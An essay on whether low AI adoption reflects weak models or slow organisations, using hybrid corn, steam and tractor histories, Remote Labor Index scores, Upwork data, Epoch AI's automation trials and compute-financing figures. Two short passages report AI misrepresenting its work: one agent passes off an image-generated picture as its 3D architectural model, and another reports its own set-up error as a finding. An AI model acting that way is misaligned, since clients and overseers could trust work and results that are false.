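
Hybrid corn spread much faster than the other three. The seed comes from crossing different strains and yields about 15% to 20% more than ordinary corn. Large-scale commercial use began in the early 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted an S-curve to adoption data for each state and for smaller districts, and found that when the curves started, how steep they were and where they levelled off all differed greatly between regions.

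The South started planting hybrid corn late because good hybrids for the region began to appear only in the mid-1940s, so the delay need not mean that southern farmers were more conservative. A hybrid that does well in Iowa may do badly in Alabama, where the growing season, insects and diseases are different. Breeders therefore had to develop new hybrids for each area (Griliches 1960, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*). Parts of Iowa had planted 10% of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. Seed companies went first to the places where they could sell the most seed, and public research stations in the Southeast produced little of use before the mid-1940s.

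Once good seed was available, farmers still took some years to switch. In the fastest areas, around Iowa, hybrid corn took about four years to go from 12% to 88% of the corn land, and in some slower areas it took eight. By then there was usually enough seed, but farmers doubted that it was any good. Almost all of them first tried it on a small part of the farm and waited for the harvest.

Farmers switched to hybrid corn faster where it was more profitable. An 18% improvement adds nine bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but fewer than four on land that yields 20, so farmers with good land gained more. Griliches suggests they switched faster partly because a big difference takes less time to notice. In western Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where yields were low and unreliable, hybrids levelled off at about 30% to 60% of the corn land, and the farmers who didn't use them were mostly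 right not to.

Even this account may oversimplify the switch. David points out that hybrids needed more fertiliser and water, which could mean buying tanks and digging wells. They also encouraged weeds, and farmers had to buy new seed each year, so one bad harvest could ruin a family without access to credit. Two neighbours with the same information could therefore get different profits from the same seed.

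Griliches himself doubted adoption curves that depend only on time. In *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"* (1998), he recalls that an appendix to his thesis tried an alternative in which adoption depended directly on profit and rose as hybrids got better and cheaper. Manuelli and Seshadri used a quite similar approach for tractors decades later.

Hybrid corn gives some support to each view. It reached Alabama twelve years or more after Iowa, mostly because seed that worked in Alabama wasn't available sooner. Adoption within each region then took four to eight years, mostly because farmers were testing seed that was already good. They adopted it faster where it was more valuable, which fits Dwarkesh's expectation that more capable AI would be adopted faster.

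### When it pays to wait for a better version

Fast improvement can also slow adoption directly. In *On technological expectations*, Nathan Rosenberg (1983) argued that economists had neglected how much a firm's decision to adopt a technology depends on what it expects the technology to become. In his view, behaviour that looks irrational if we assume nothing will change often makes sense once we consider what the buyer expects.

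Suppose a machine costs $100 and saves $30 a year, and the buyer will need it for five years. Buying it now brings a net gain of 5 × 30 − 100, or $50. If a machine that saves $60 a year will go on sale next year at the same price, waiting leaves four years of use and brings a net gain of 4 × 60 − 100, or $140. The buyer should wait, as the imaginary insurer did when it expected integration to get cheaper.

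If the yearly saving keeps rising by $30 with each new version, it pays to wait even longer.

| Years waited | Yearly saving | Years of use | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $30 | 5 | $50 |
| 1 | $60 | 4 | $140 |
| 2 | $90 | 3 | $170 |
| 3 | $120 | 2 | $140 |
| 4 | $150 | 1 | $50 |

The best choice is to wait two years. During that time an outsider would see a profitable machine that nobody buys, but would be wrong to conclude that the machine is no good or that the buyers are unwilling to change.

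There is some evidence that real buyers think like this. In *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, Weiss (1994) modelled firms that expect further improvements and found empirical support for Rosenberg's argument. Manuelli and Seshadri include a similar effect in their tractor model. If people expect tractors to get cheaper to make, they expect a tractor bought today to lose value quickly, so renting one costs more in the meantime.

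When buyers put off a profitable technology because they expect it to improve, neither the shortfall view nor the lag view obviously explains the delay. The technology is already good enough, and the users aren't slow, since they would buy straight away if they thought progress had stopped. Low sales may even be a sign that buyers expect rapid progress.

But waiting makes sense only if the buyer has to commit a lot of money. If the machine in the example cost $10 instead of $100, the buyer could get today's version, use it for a year and then replace it. That would bring in $250 (30 − 10 + 4 × 60 − 10), compared with $230 from waiting.

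### What carries over to AI

An AI subscription is closer to the $10 machine. A firm can start this month and cancel next month, so the model's price is little reason to wait. But it can't recover what it spends on integration. A firm should be willing to invest now in things that will help with any future model, such as tidy records. It has good reason to hold off on elaborate software that works around a weakness of the current model, since the next model may not have it.

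Improvements to AI also reach users much faster than improvements to older technologies did. Manuelli and Seshadri assume that a tractor never gets better after it leaves the factory, which is roughly true. If tractors last 20 years and farmers replace them at an even rate, only 5% of the fleet will have a new feature a year after it comes out. An AI company can give a better model to every customer on the same day. This removes most of the delay that came from owners keeping steam plants and tractors that still worked. Some delay remains because AI companies need enough chips to run the new model, and customers may want to test it before relying on it.

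AI is also improving much faster than steam engines did. Between Watt's time and the early 20th century, the coal needed for a unit of steam power halved about once every 35 years. In OpenAI's in-house data, the length of tasks that agents complete reliably doubled about every year and a half, which was the slower of the two growth rates we got. Doubling task length isn't equivalent to halving coal use, so we can't simply divide one number by the other. But if steam spread slowly because engines improved slowly, the same process could take years with AI instead of most of a century.

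Crafts gives some support for the view that past technologies spread slowly because they were still improving. He found that computers and communications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever did in Britain, and he notes that steam had no equivalent of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip. He estimates that the main effect on productivity took about 80 years to arrive for steam and 40 for electricity, and he considers the effect of computers quite fast. Three technologies are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to assume that every technology must wait several decades.

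The comparison with AI works much better for reorganisation. Buying AI licences but leaving the approval process alone is much like using a motor to turn a factory's old shafts. A better model won't by itself shorten the approvals, just as a better motor didn't move the machines to more sensible places on the factory floor. Unlike a motor, though, an AI can at least suggest a new process.

New factories and new firms adopted electric motors more easily than old ones did, and old equipment is less of an obstacle to AI than it was to electricity. Most firms will therefore probably need less time to reorganise around AI than the thirty years that factories took after 1900. We can't tell how much less, because the histories don't separate the time factory owners spent waiting for old plants to wear out from the time they spent working out how to use motors.

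AI is about as easy to try as hybrid corn was. An employee can use it on one task, as a farmer could plant new seed in one corner of a field. But the farmer could count the bushels after one harvest, whereas the developers in METR's trial used AI on many tasks and were still poor judges of whether it saved them time. We should expect adoption to be fastest where the gain is large and easy to see, as it often is in coding.

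AI companies put much of their early effort into tools for programmers, much as seed companies began with the Corn Belt. An accountant who gets little out of AI may be in the position of an Alabama farmer in 1938, for whom nobody had yet bred a suitable hybrid.

Wages affect AI adoption, as they did the adoption of tractors. If a recession lowered wages, or if AI itself lowered pay in some occupations, adoption could slow for reasons unrelated to the models' quality. Adoption may also be slower in countries where wages are low.

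The history of steam engines and tractors makes it look more reasonable to infer, as Dwarkesh does, that AI is little used because it lacks abilities, since people who didn't buy the early machines were usually right not to. It gives much weaker support to the claim that AI will take decades to transform the economy. If steam engines and tractors spread slowly mainly because they were slow to improve, the delay for AI depends on how fast models improve, which can't be inferred from the history of tractors. History supports a delay of decades only if the past delays came from users, and the best evidence for that is the factories that installed electric motors but kept their old shafts.

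## Telling a capability shortfall from an adoption lag in the data

With AI, we can come close to testing whether firms would adopt a technology if it were better, because thousands of them can use the same model on the same day and all get a better one a few months later. We can't run that test on earlier technologies, for example by offering a factory owner in 1890 the motors of 1920. The shortfall view and the lag view predict different results from several comparisons of this kind.

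| Comparison | Shortfall view predicts | Lag view predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same model at different firms | Firms that do similar work get similarly little out of it | Small and new firms are well ahead |
| The same firm before and after a new model | Use jumps soon after the release | Use rises at the firm's own pace |
| Work that clients buy by the finished piece | AI rarely produces work they would accept | AI produces acceptable work, and clients soon switch |
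| Users who have tried a tool | Many give it up, even keen ones | Few give it up once it is working |

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, argues that slow adoption caused by regulation or entrenched interests needn't mean that progress towards AGI is slow, but that slow adoption caused by inertia might mean that AI is still inflexible. A delay that looks like the user's fault can therefore point to a capability shortfall. This makes slow organisations poor test cases, so it's better to look at users who have little inertia.

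### Firms of different size and age

A two-person shop has no procurement department or compliance staff. If those are what slow AI adoption, tiny firms should be far ahead of large ones, much as Amodei says start-ups are.

In official US data, large firms use AI more than small ones. Between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI in the six months to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Your AI Reference (2026) puts the share at 37% for firms with at least 250 employees, 32% for those with 100 to 249, and under 20% for those with four or fewer. Use among firms with fewer than 20 workers hardly changed over those six months. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* shows a similar pattern in August.

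Higher reported AI use among large firms is weak evidence against the lag view, because the survey question favours them. It asks about AI in any business function, so a company of 5,000 counts as a user even if only one marketing team uses it. If each employee independently had a 1% chance of bringing AI into the firm, 4% of four-person firms would use it, compared with 92% of 250-person firms. The actual gap is only about twofold, so small firms may well use AI more per employee. Large firms can also spread the cost of integration over more staff, which gives them a reason to adopt first whichever view is right.

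Depth of use doesn't distinguish a capability shortfall from an adoption lag either. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Those firms may not have tried AI in their other functions yet, or they may have found that it doesn't help there.

A firm's age is probably a better test than its size, since a new firm can organise its work around AI from the start. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues) found that young firms used AI more in 2023 and 2024, which fits the lag view. But the most common reason firms gave for not using AI was that it didn't apply to their business. That fits the shortfall view better, unless those firms hadn't looked into it. Models have improved a lot since then, so these findings are weak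 evidence about 2026. We also can't just extend the old figures, because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). It had previously asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services".

### The Remote Labor Index

The best test with little employer friction is the Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched in October 2025. AI agents attempt freelance projects that a professional has already completed, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. Friction is low because a freelance client sends a brief and some files and gets finished work back, without having to reorganise anything.

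Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 projects, including product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers from Upwork, bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, added some projects from elsewhere, and filtered the collection heavily. The projects had taken professionals an average of 29 hours (median 11.5), and their average price was $633 (median $200).

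The agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether it is at least as good and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but close to that much agreement is expected by chance when almost every project fails. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time.

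The table gives some of the scores from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, with the number of projects each percentage implies.

| Model | Scores published | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
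| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

The 2025 scores are now out of date. Manus, the best agent when the benchmark launched, would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Nearly half of the agents' work was of poor quality and over a third was incomplete. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did best at sound effects, logos, report writing and simple interactive charts.

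Those first scores probably understated what the models could do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that agents originally had one hour for each project and computers with little relevant software. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had 24 hours, over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would.

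Better set-ups don't seem to explain most of the rise, though. Brand and Burnham note that Claude Opus 4.5 already had much more time and software but still scored only about 4%. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same kind of set-up, although its budget was $150 per project instead of $50.

Some early reports, such as one in the newsletter Import AI (2026), put Fable 5 at 16.1%. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), explains that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the others, so the missing projects made little difference. The later models Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra aren't on the July leaderboard and might well do better.

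Failing five projects out of six is strong evidence of a capability shortfall in this kind of work. The agents didn't have to get through procurement or wait for anyone to retrain, and the brief contained what they needed to know. Some friction remained, since the agents had to use free substitutes for Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360, which don't run on the test's Linux machines.

The agents also weren't obviously cheap. If every Fable 5 attempt had used its whole budget, each project that passed would have cost about $950, more than the professionals charged on average. The true figure is lower because most attempts probably cost less than $150, but the client would also have to identify the one in six that was good enough.

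AI doesn't yet seem able to do that checking. When the Center for AI Safety had an agent judge the work, the agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator rather than from its own crude 3D model, and a client would have had to open the model to notice.

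The index is much weaker evidence about other work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring, project management and anything else that requires dealing with clients or coworkers. They also left out back-end programming, which is hard to assess by looking at the result. Brand and Burnham think this is why so many of the projects involve design and multimedia. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI could replace an employee, because the projects need little knowledge of any particular company.

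### What freelance clients did

Clients who hire freelancers make a new choice for each project, so they should switch to AI quickly once it can do the work. A study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA tested something close to this with about 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by only about 7% after ChatGPT came out, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026).

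A 7% fall over more than three years is small for a market with so little friction, which fits a capability shortfall. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was still about 4% when the data end, so it isn't surprising that clients kept hiring people.

But freelancers can use AI too, so a lot of AI use could not show up in the number of contracts. Siddiq and Zhang also found that education, work history and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. This might happen if AI helped weaker freelancers produce work nearly as good as stronger freelancers' work. AI could then be doing a growing share of the work while clients hired almost as many people as before.

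Demand is also moving between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Clients may spend some of their savings from routine tasks on freelancers who know how to use AI, which would make AI's effect on total hiring harder to see.

### One small organisation before and after better models

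Epoch AI is close to an ideal early adopter. Its staff study AI for a living, follow every new model, and are presumably free to use whichever they like. Epoch AI reports that in February one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to get the best AI agents to do his job, and they failed every task he gave them.

In October, Epoch AI tried again to automate some of its normal work, testing six models on 11 tasks such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Epoch AI still couldn't hand over any of the tasks, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back for changes.

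Some of the mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra didn't give the models it was testing enough room to finish their answers, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A person who didn't check the set-up could easily have believed it.

Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI removed that one task from the test and began to partly automate it in its daily work. The staff started using a model once it was good enough, without needing years to reorganise, which is what the shortfall view predicts.

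Taking out the chart task also makes the other results look worse, because a test that drops whatever AI can do leaves only tasks that AI fails. In November, Epoch AI tested six models again, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard. This result would be more informative if we knew how many tasks Epoch AI had stopped testing because the models could do them.

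Epoch AI is only one organisation, with 11 tasks and its own preferences for charts, so its results may not hold elsewhere. One two-person shop might find that AI can handle nearly all of its bookkeeping and customer emails, while a similar shop might give up after a week. Owners are also more likely to write about automating their business if it went unusually well or badly. Such accounts can show that a result is possible, but they are a poor guide to how common it is.

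### Users who give up

We can learn more from a firm that stops using AI than from one that never started. The insurer whose AI could do 40% of the work was right to refuse it, because integration cost too much. If it had already paid for integration, it should have kept the AI, which would still save it $0.5 million a year. Quitting after full integration therefore suggests that the AI wasn't saving money, or that the firm had found something better.

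But many users quit before they get that far. An accountant who cancels a chatbot after two weeks may have found it useless, or may never have connected it to the firm's records. To tell these explanations apart, a survey would need to record how far each user got and whether they came back when a better model appeared.

The Census figures don't show how many firms stop using AI. If 200 out of 1,000 firms use AI, and 60 stop while another 60 start, the adoption rate stays at 20%. Firms' plans are slightly more informative. The Federal Reserve reports that around 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption by the end of June was in line with this. So there was no obvious wave of abandoned projects, although some could have gone undetected.

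The clearest evidence on whether people give up on AI comes from programmers, and it suggests that they keep using it. Some of the developers METR tried to recruit were unwilling to work without AI, so even if they overrated it, they clearly hadn't given up on it.

### How far the evidence should move a forecast

A small calculation shows why the choice of user matters so much. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose we start with even odds between the shortfall view and the lag view, and then learn something new. Bayes' rule gives

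*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under shortfall / chance of the evidence under lag)*

Slow adoption by large firms is likely on both views, say 90% under shortfall and 80% under lag, so observing it raises the probability of shortfall only from 50% to 53%. It would be stronger evidence if a user with very little friction tried hard to use AI and failed. We might expect this 80% of the time under shortfall but only 20% under lag, so observing it would raise the probability of shortfall from 50% to 80%.

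If a capability shortfall delays transformative AI by five years on average, the expected arrival date shifts by five years times the change in the probability of a shortfall.

| Evidence | Probability of shortfall afterwards | Change in expected date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large firms adopt slowly | 53% | 0.15 years later |
| A low-friction user fails | 80% | 1.5 years later |

The failure moves the forecast ten times as far. Slow large firms barely affect it, delaying the expected date by less than two months.

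Fast adoption by large firms would be stronger evidence than slow adoption is. Using the same numbers, fast adoption happens 10% of the time if there is a capability shortfall and 20% of the time if there is an adoption lag. Observing it would lower the probability of a shortfall to 33% and make the expected date of transformative AI ten months earlier.

Collecting data on more slow firms does little to strengthen weak evidence of a capability shortfall, because the firms tend to have similar budget cycles and rules. If an adoption lag explains why one of ten firms is slow, it probably explains the other nine too, so the tenth firm adds almost no evidence. Ten slow firms would raise the probability of a shortfall to 76% if each were independent evidence, but the actual increase is smaller.

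The estimate also depends on the assumption that a shortfall would delay transformative AI by five years. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about nine months. If progress like that leads us to assume a delay of only one year, the low-friction failure moves the expected date by 0.3 years instead of 1.5. We could then be fairly sure that current models fall short and still expect transformative AI soon.

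The 80% and 20% also have to fit the type of work being tested. Someone who holds the lag view about programming might always have expected AI to be bad at editing video, so for them its failure on the Remote Labor Index is hardly evidence.

### Coding and other work

The evidence for a lag is strongest in software, given the coding results that Kinniment and colleagues reported. Yet only about 40% of firms in the US information sector used AI in any function in the spring of 2026, according to Your AI Reference. That sector also includes film studios and newspapers, so we can't assume the other 60% are software companies. Still, where AI is already this good at the work, slow approvals and old habits are more likely than weak models to explain low use.

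In design, video and architecture, the Remote Labor Index points fairly clearly to a capability shortfall. It also shows why we can't apply METR's time horizons to this work. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. In minutes, models could finish digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

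Law, banking and consulting are harder to judge. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks from these fields that take experts about two hours, Brand and Burnham put the best score at 30% in February. By September it was 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Mercor has updated the benchmark since its first version, so the two scores may not be fully comparable. If most of the rise is real, firms in these fields are unlikely to have changed their work as fast as the models improved, and the adoption lag is probably growing. But the tasks, like those in GDPval, come with complete instructions, and the models don't have to deal with clients who change their minds.

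A single verdict for the whole economy would hide the differences between kinds of work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that coding is a tenth of the work AI might take over, and that the chance that low use is mainly an adoption lag is 80% in coding and 20% in everything else. The weighted average is 26%, which would point to a capability shortfall even in coding, where a lag is the more likely explanation. That makes the average a bad basis for predicting what happens to software companies, including the ones that build AI.

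## How slow adoption could itself delay better models

AI companies need sales and confident investors to buy chips for their next models, so slow adoption could delay those models. This could happen even if low use is no evidence about what today's models can do. Models may also need experience of real jobs before they can do them well, and they can't get that experience from firms that don't use them.

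### Sales, investors and chips

A lab uses some of its chips to serve customers and the rest to train new models and run experiments. Customers pay part of the bill, and investors and lenders pay the rest because they expect sales to grow. If sales fall short of those expectations, the lab orders fewer chips for the following years, so it trains its next models less and runs fewer experiments.

Suppose a future model needs 64 times as much computing power as today's. If computing power grows fourfold a year, reaching that level takes three years. If weak sales cut growth to twofold a year, it takes six.

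Fourfold is probably a little high. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and Amodei said in February that the amount the industry builds roughly triples each year.

Investors are unlikely to pay for a huge increase in computing power all at once. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they will fund perhaps a tenfold increase, wait to see what the products earn, and then decide again. Each round also takes longer than the last, because a lab can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that these delays move the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to about 2035. Slow adoption would add to the delay, because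 investors would have to wait longer to find out whether the last round had paid off.

Amodei worries that buying too much computing power could bankrupt Anthropic because of these lead times. The company has to reserve data centres a year or two before it knows what it will earn from them. He told Patel that if he bought enough to support tenfold annual revenue growth, growing only fivefold or reaching the target a year late would ruin the company. He therefore bought less, accepting that Anthropic might not be able to serve everyone who wanted its models. So uncertainty about adoption can reduce a lab's orders even when its sales are going very well.

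Anthropic has still committed to spending $900.9 billion on purchases and leases, mostly for computing, as EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year from 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less, according to EconoTimes. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

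After the first year, the commitments up to 2030 average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, so its sales would have to rise by almost half just to cover them. That looks easy if sales keep growing as they did in 2026, but very hard if they level off. The company also has little margin for error. In the third quarter, $5 billion of short-term computing power helped turn a $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

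Weak sales could speed up research at first. In a simplified example of Amodei's, a lab buys $100 billion of computing power a year. It uses half for research and half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. If it gets only half the customers it expected, the lab needs just $25 billion of computing power to serve them, which leaves $75 billion for research. It loses $25 billion, but its researchers have 50% more computing power than they expected. The harm comes a year or two later, when the lab can't afford to order as many chips.

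### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Investors' confidence dropped sharply in the autumn. Five technology companies were on course to spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and fears about this spending helped to wipe $1 trillion off the Nasdaq 100 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4% after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*).

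Three weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that then spends the money on its chips. The Bank estimated that the large cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments came to over $4 trillion. Investors could come to expect less revenue from AI without the models getting any worse, and the Bank warned that such a change could put these commitments under strain, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

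So far, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon have all signalled that they will keep spending heavily on data centres and chips (Kitson, 2026, *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*). Analysts trimmed their spending forecasts, but companies that rent out chips said they had customers lined up for years (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). This fits Todd's point, made in reply to a reader, that shares can crash without investment falling much. He agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot.

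The autumn was only a weak test, though, because a few weeks is a short time when companies order data centres years ahead. Investors were also reacting to voters' hostility to data centres, and AI sales were still growing. A year in which sales stalled would be a better test.

*If an AI financial bubble popped* points out that a crash can also be evidence about AI, because it may mean investors have found reasons to doubt the technology. But the loss of funding would delay AI even if the investors were wrong.

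### From fewer chips to slower progress

How much slower would AI improve with fewer chips? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the idea that a model's time horizon depends on two things multiplied together: the computing power used to train it, and how efficiently the training algorithms use that power. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing power. Good ideas get harder to find, so researchers need more and more experiments to keep up the same rate of improvement. In the long run, both things therefore grow in proportion to the growth of computing power, and

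*growth rate of time horizon = k × growth rate of computing power*

where *k* is a constant estimated from past data and growth rates are in doublings per year. Fourfold growth is two doublings a year and twofold growth is one, so in this example the time horizon would double half as often. If the lab's staff kept growing at the old rate, the authors estimate that halving the growth of computing power would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

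They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. The projected date for the first AI with a one-month time horizon, at a 50% success rate, moved from 2029 to 2033. Both dates now look too late, because time horizons have grown much faster since the projections were made.

That acceleration is also a problem for the formula. When Whitfill and colleagues wrote, time horizons had been doubling about every seven months, and METR now puts the figure at 3.6 months. If the formula were exactly right, computing power would have to be growing about twice as fast as before, but Epoch AI's chip data don't show growth close to that. Labs may have shifted more chips to research, and METR has changed its tasks, but something other than computing power has probably contributed to the acceleration too.

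In the model used in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the pace of progress depends on the square root of the computing power used for research, so a lab needs four times as much to progress twice as fast. If a lab's computing power stopped growing, its models would keep improving at the same pace or faster, whereas Whitfill and colleagues' formula implies that its models' time horizon would stop growing.

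We can use both models to estimate how long three years of progress, at fourfold annual growth in computing power, would take at other growth rates. The table assumes that labs always use the same share of their chips for research.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Whitfill and colleagues | *Agreements Have a Clock* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourfold | 3 years | 3 years |
| Threefold | 3.8 years | 3.4 years |
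| Twofold | 6 years | 4.3 years |
| 1.4-fold | 12.4 years | 5.9 years |

The last row roughly shows what would happen if spending stopped growing and only the chips improved. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts this from about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. By its estimates, a leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which investors probably wouldn't pay for without very large sales.

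A slowdown would also take time to have its full effect. A commenter on that essay predicts that if growth in computing power slows greatly by 2029, progress will become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. Labs take a while to learn how to use their biggest systems, and they would have more time to get the most out of the chips they already had.

Money may matter less if algorithms keep improving. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times more efficient each year, so a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost under $300 million next year. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about two to 37 times, and in their model the improvement depends on a growing supply of chips for experiments. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts that limits on computing power will somewhat slow the growth of time horizons, and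 that more work on algorithms will partly offset this.

### Learning from deployment

Even a lab with unlimited chips might need customers to give its models practice at real work. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research won't quickly lead to AI that is superhuman at everything, because models need practice and most of it is available only in the real world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Reed expects an isolated data centre full of automated researchers to produce models that keep improving on tests without getting much better at the work itself.

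Reed argues that models can learn programming from the work itself because programmers have put enormous amounts of code online. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job step by step. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Building models that learn more from each example wouldn't solve this problem, because there are no examples to learn from.

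Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap. A lab that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether its simulation is any good. Some of the information also doesn't exist until a product is on sale, because nobody knows what customers will choose until they choose it. Reed considers this a version of an argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek. He concludes that labs will have to deploy their models throughout the economy and persuade customers to share the resulting data, or recreate parts of the economy themselves, which would also be slow and expensive.

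If Reed is right, slow adoption directly delays what models can do. Suppose a model could learn to run a clinic only through five rounds of trial and correction, each lasting six months. It would need two and a half years from the day the first clinic let it start, no matter how many chips the lab had. If clinics waited three years to let it start, the ability would be delayed by three years.

Dwarkesh Patel has a stronger version of the same idea. In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he imagined copies of a model doing different jobs across the economy and pooling what they learned. He thinks this could look like a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", even if models weren't designing better successors. It would require continual learning, but if labs achieved that, every new customer could help improve the model, and slow adoption would delay better models more than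 it does now.

Labs might not need many customers for this, however. Dwarkesh expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a lot and the next thousand to learn less. If every tenfold increase in copies adds the same amount of learning, 10,000 copies would learn two thirds as much as a million. A lab would then need a few cooperative firms in each line of work, not most of the economy. Some workers in most occupations already use AI, so labs probably have some access to most kinds of office work, although many of those users may not share their data.

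Labs also pay for simulated practice. Dwarkesh describes a supply chain of companies that build training tasks, such as using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. Reed cites one of these companies, Mechanize, where an engineer spends about a week building a task to fix a single failure in a leading model. He takes this as a sign that progress is piecemeal.

But piecemeal progress may be affordable. Fixing 10,000 failures would take about 200 engineers one year. At $500,000 per engineer, that would cost $100 million, or about 1% of the $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. Fixing a million failures would be much harder, taking 20,000 engineers one year and costing $10 billion. Affordability therefore depends largely on how many separate skills the economy needs, and on whether training for one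 improves the others. Amodei said in February that Anthropic already saw substantial improvement spreading from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. Reed wrote in May that he still hadn't seen compelling evidence that this kind of training generalises well.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold, which is some evidence against Reed's argument, because models that failed almost all of the index's freelance projects can't have had much successful practice on the job. His argument is more convincing for work the index leaves out, such as sales, negotiation and management, where success depends on how other people react.

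Deployment would matter less if AI could change the world without learning these jobs. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AI would be transformational even if models stayed at roughly the level they had reached when he wrote, because people would gradually build around what the models could do.

### When the delay would be large

Slow adoption hurts labs' finances only if it reduces sales or lowers investors' expectations. A firm that buys licences but doesn't change how it works still pays for them, at least until it cancels. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than the $12.1 billion it spent on computing for research and for serving customers, even though US productivity had hardly changed.

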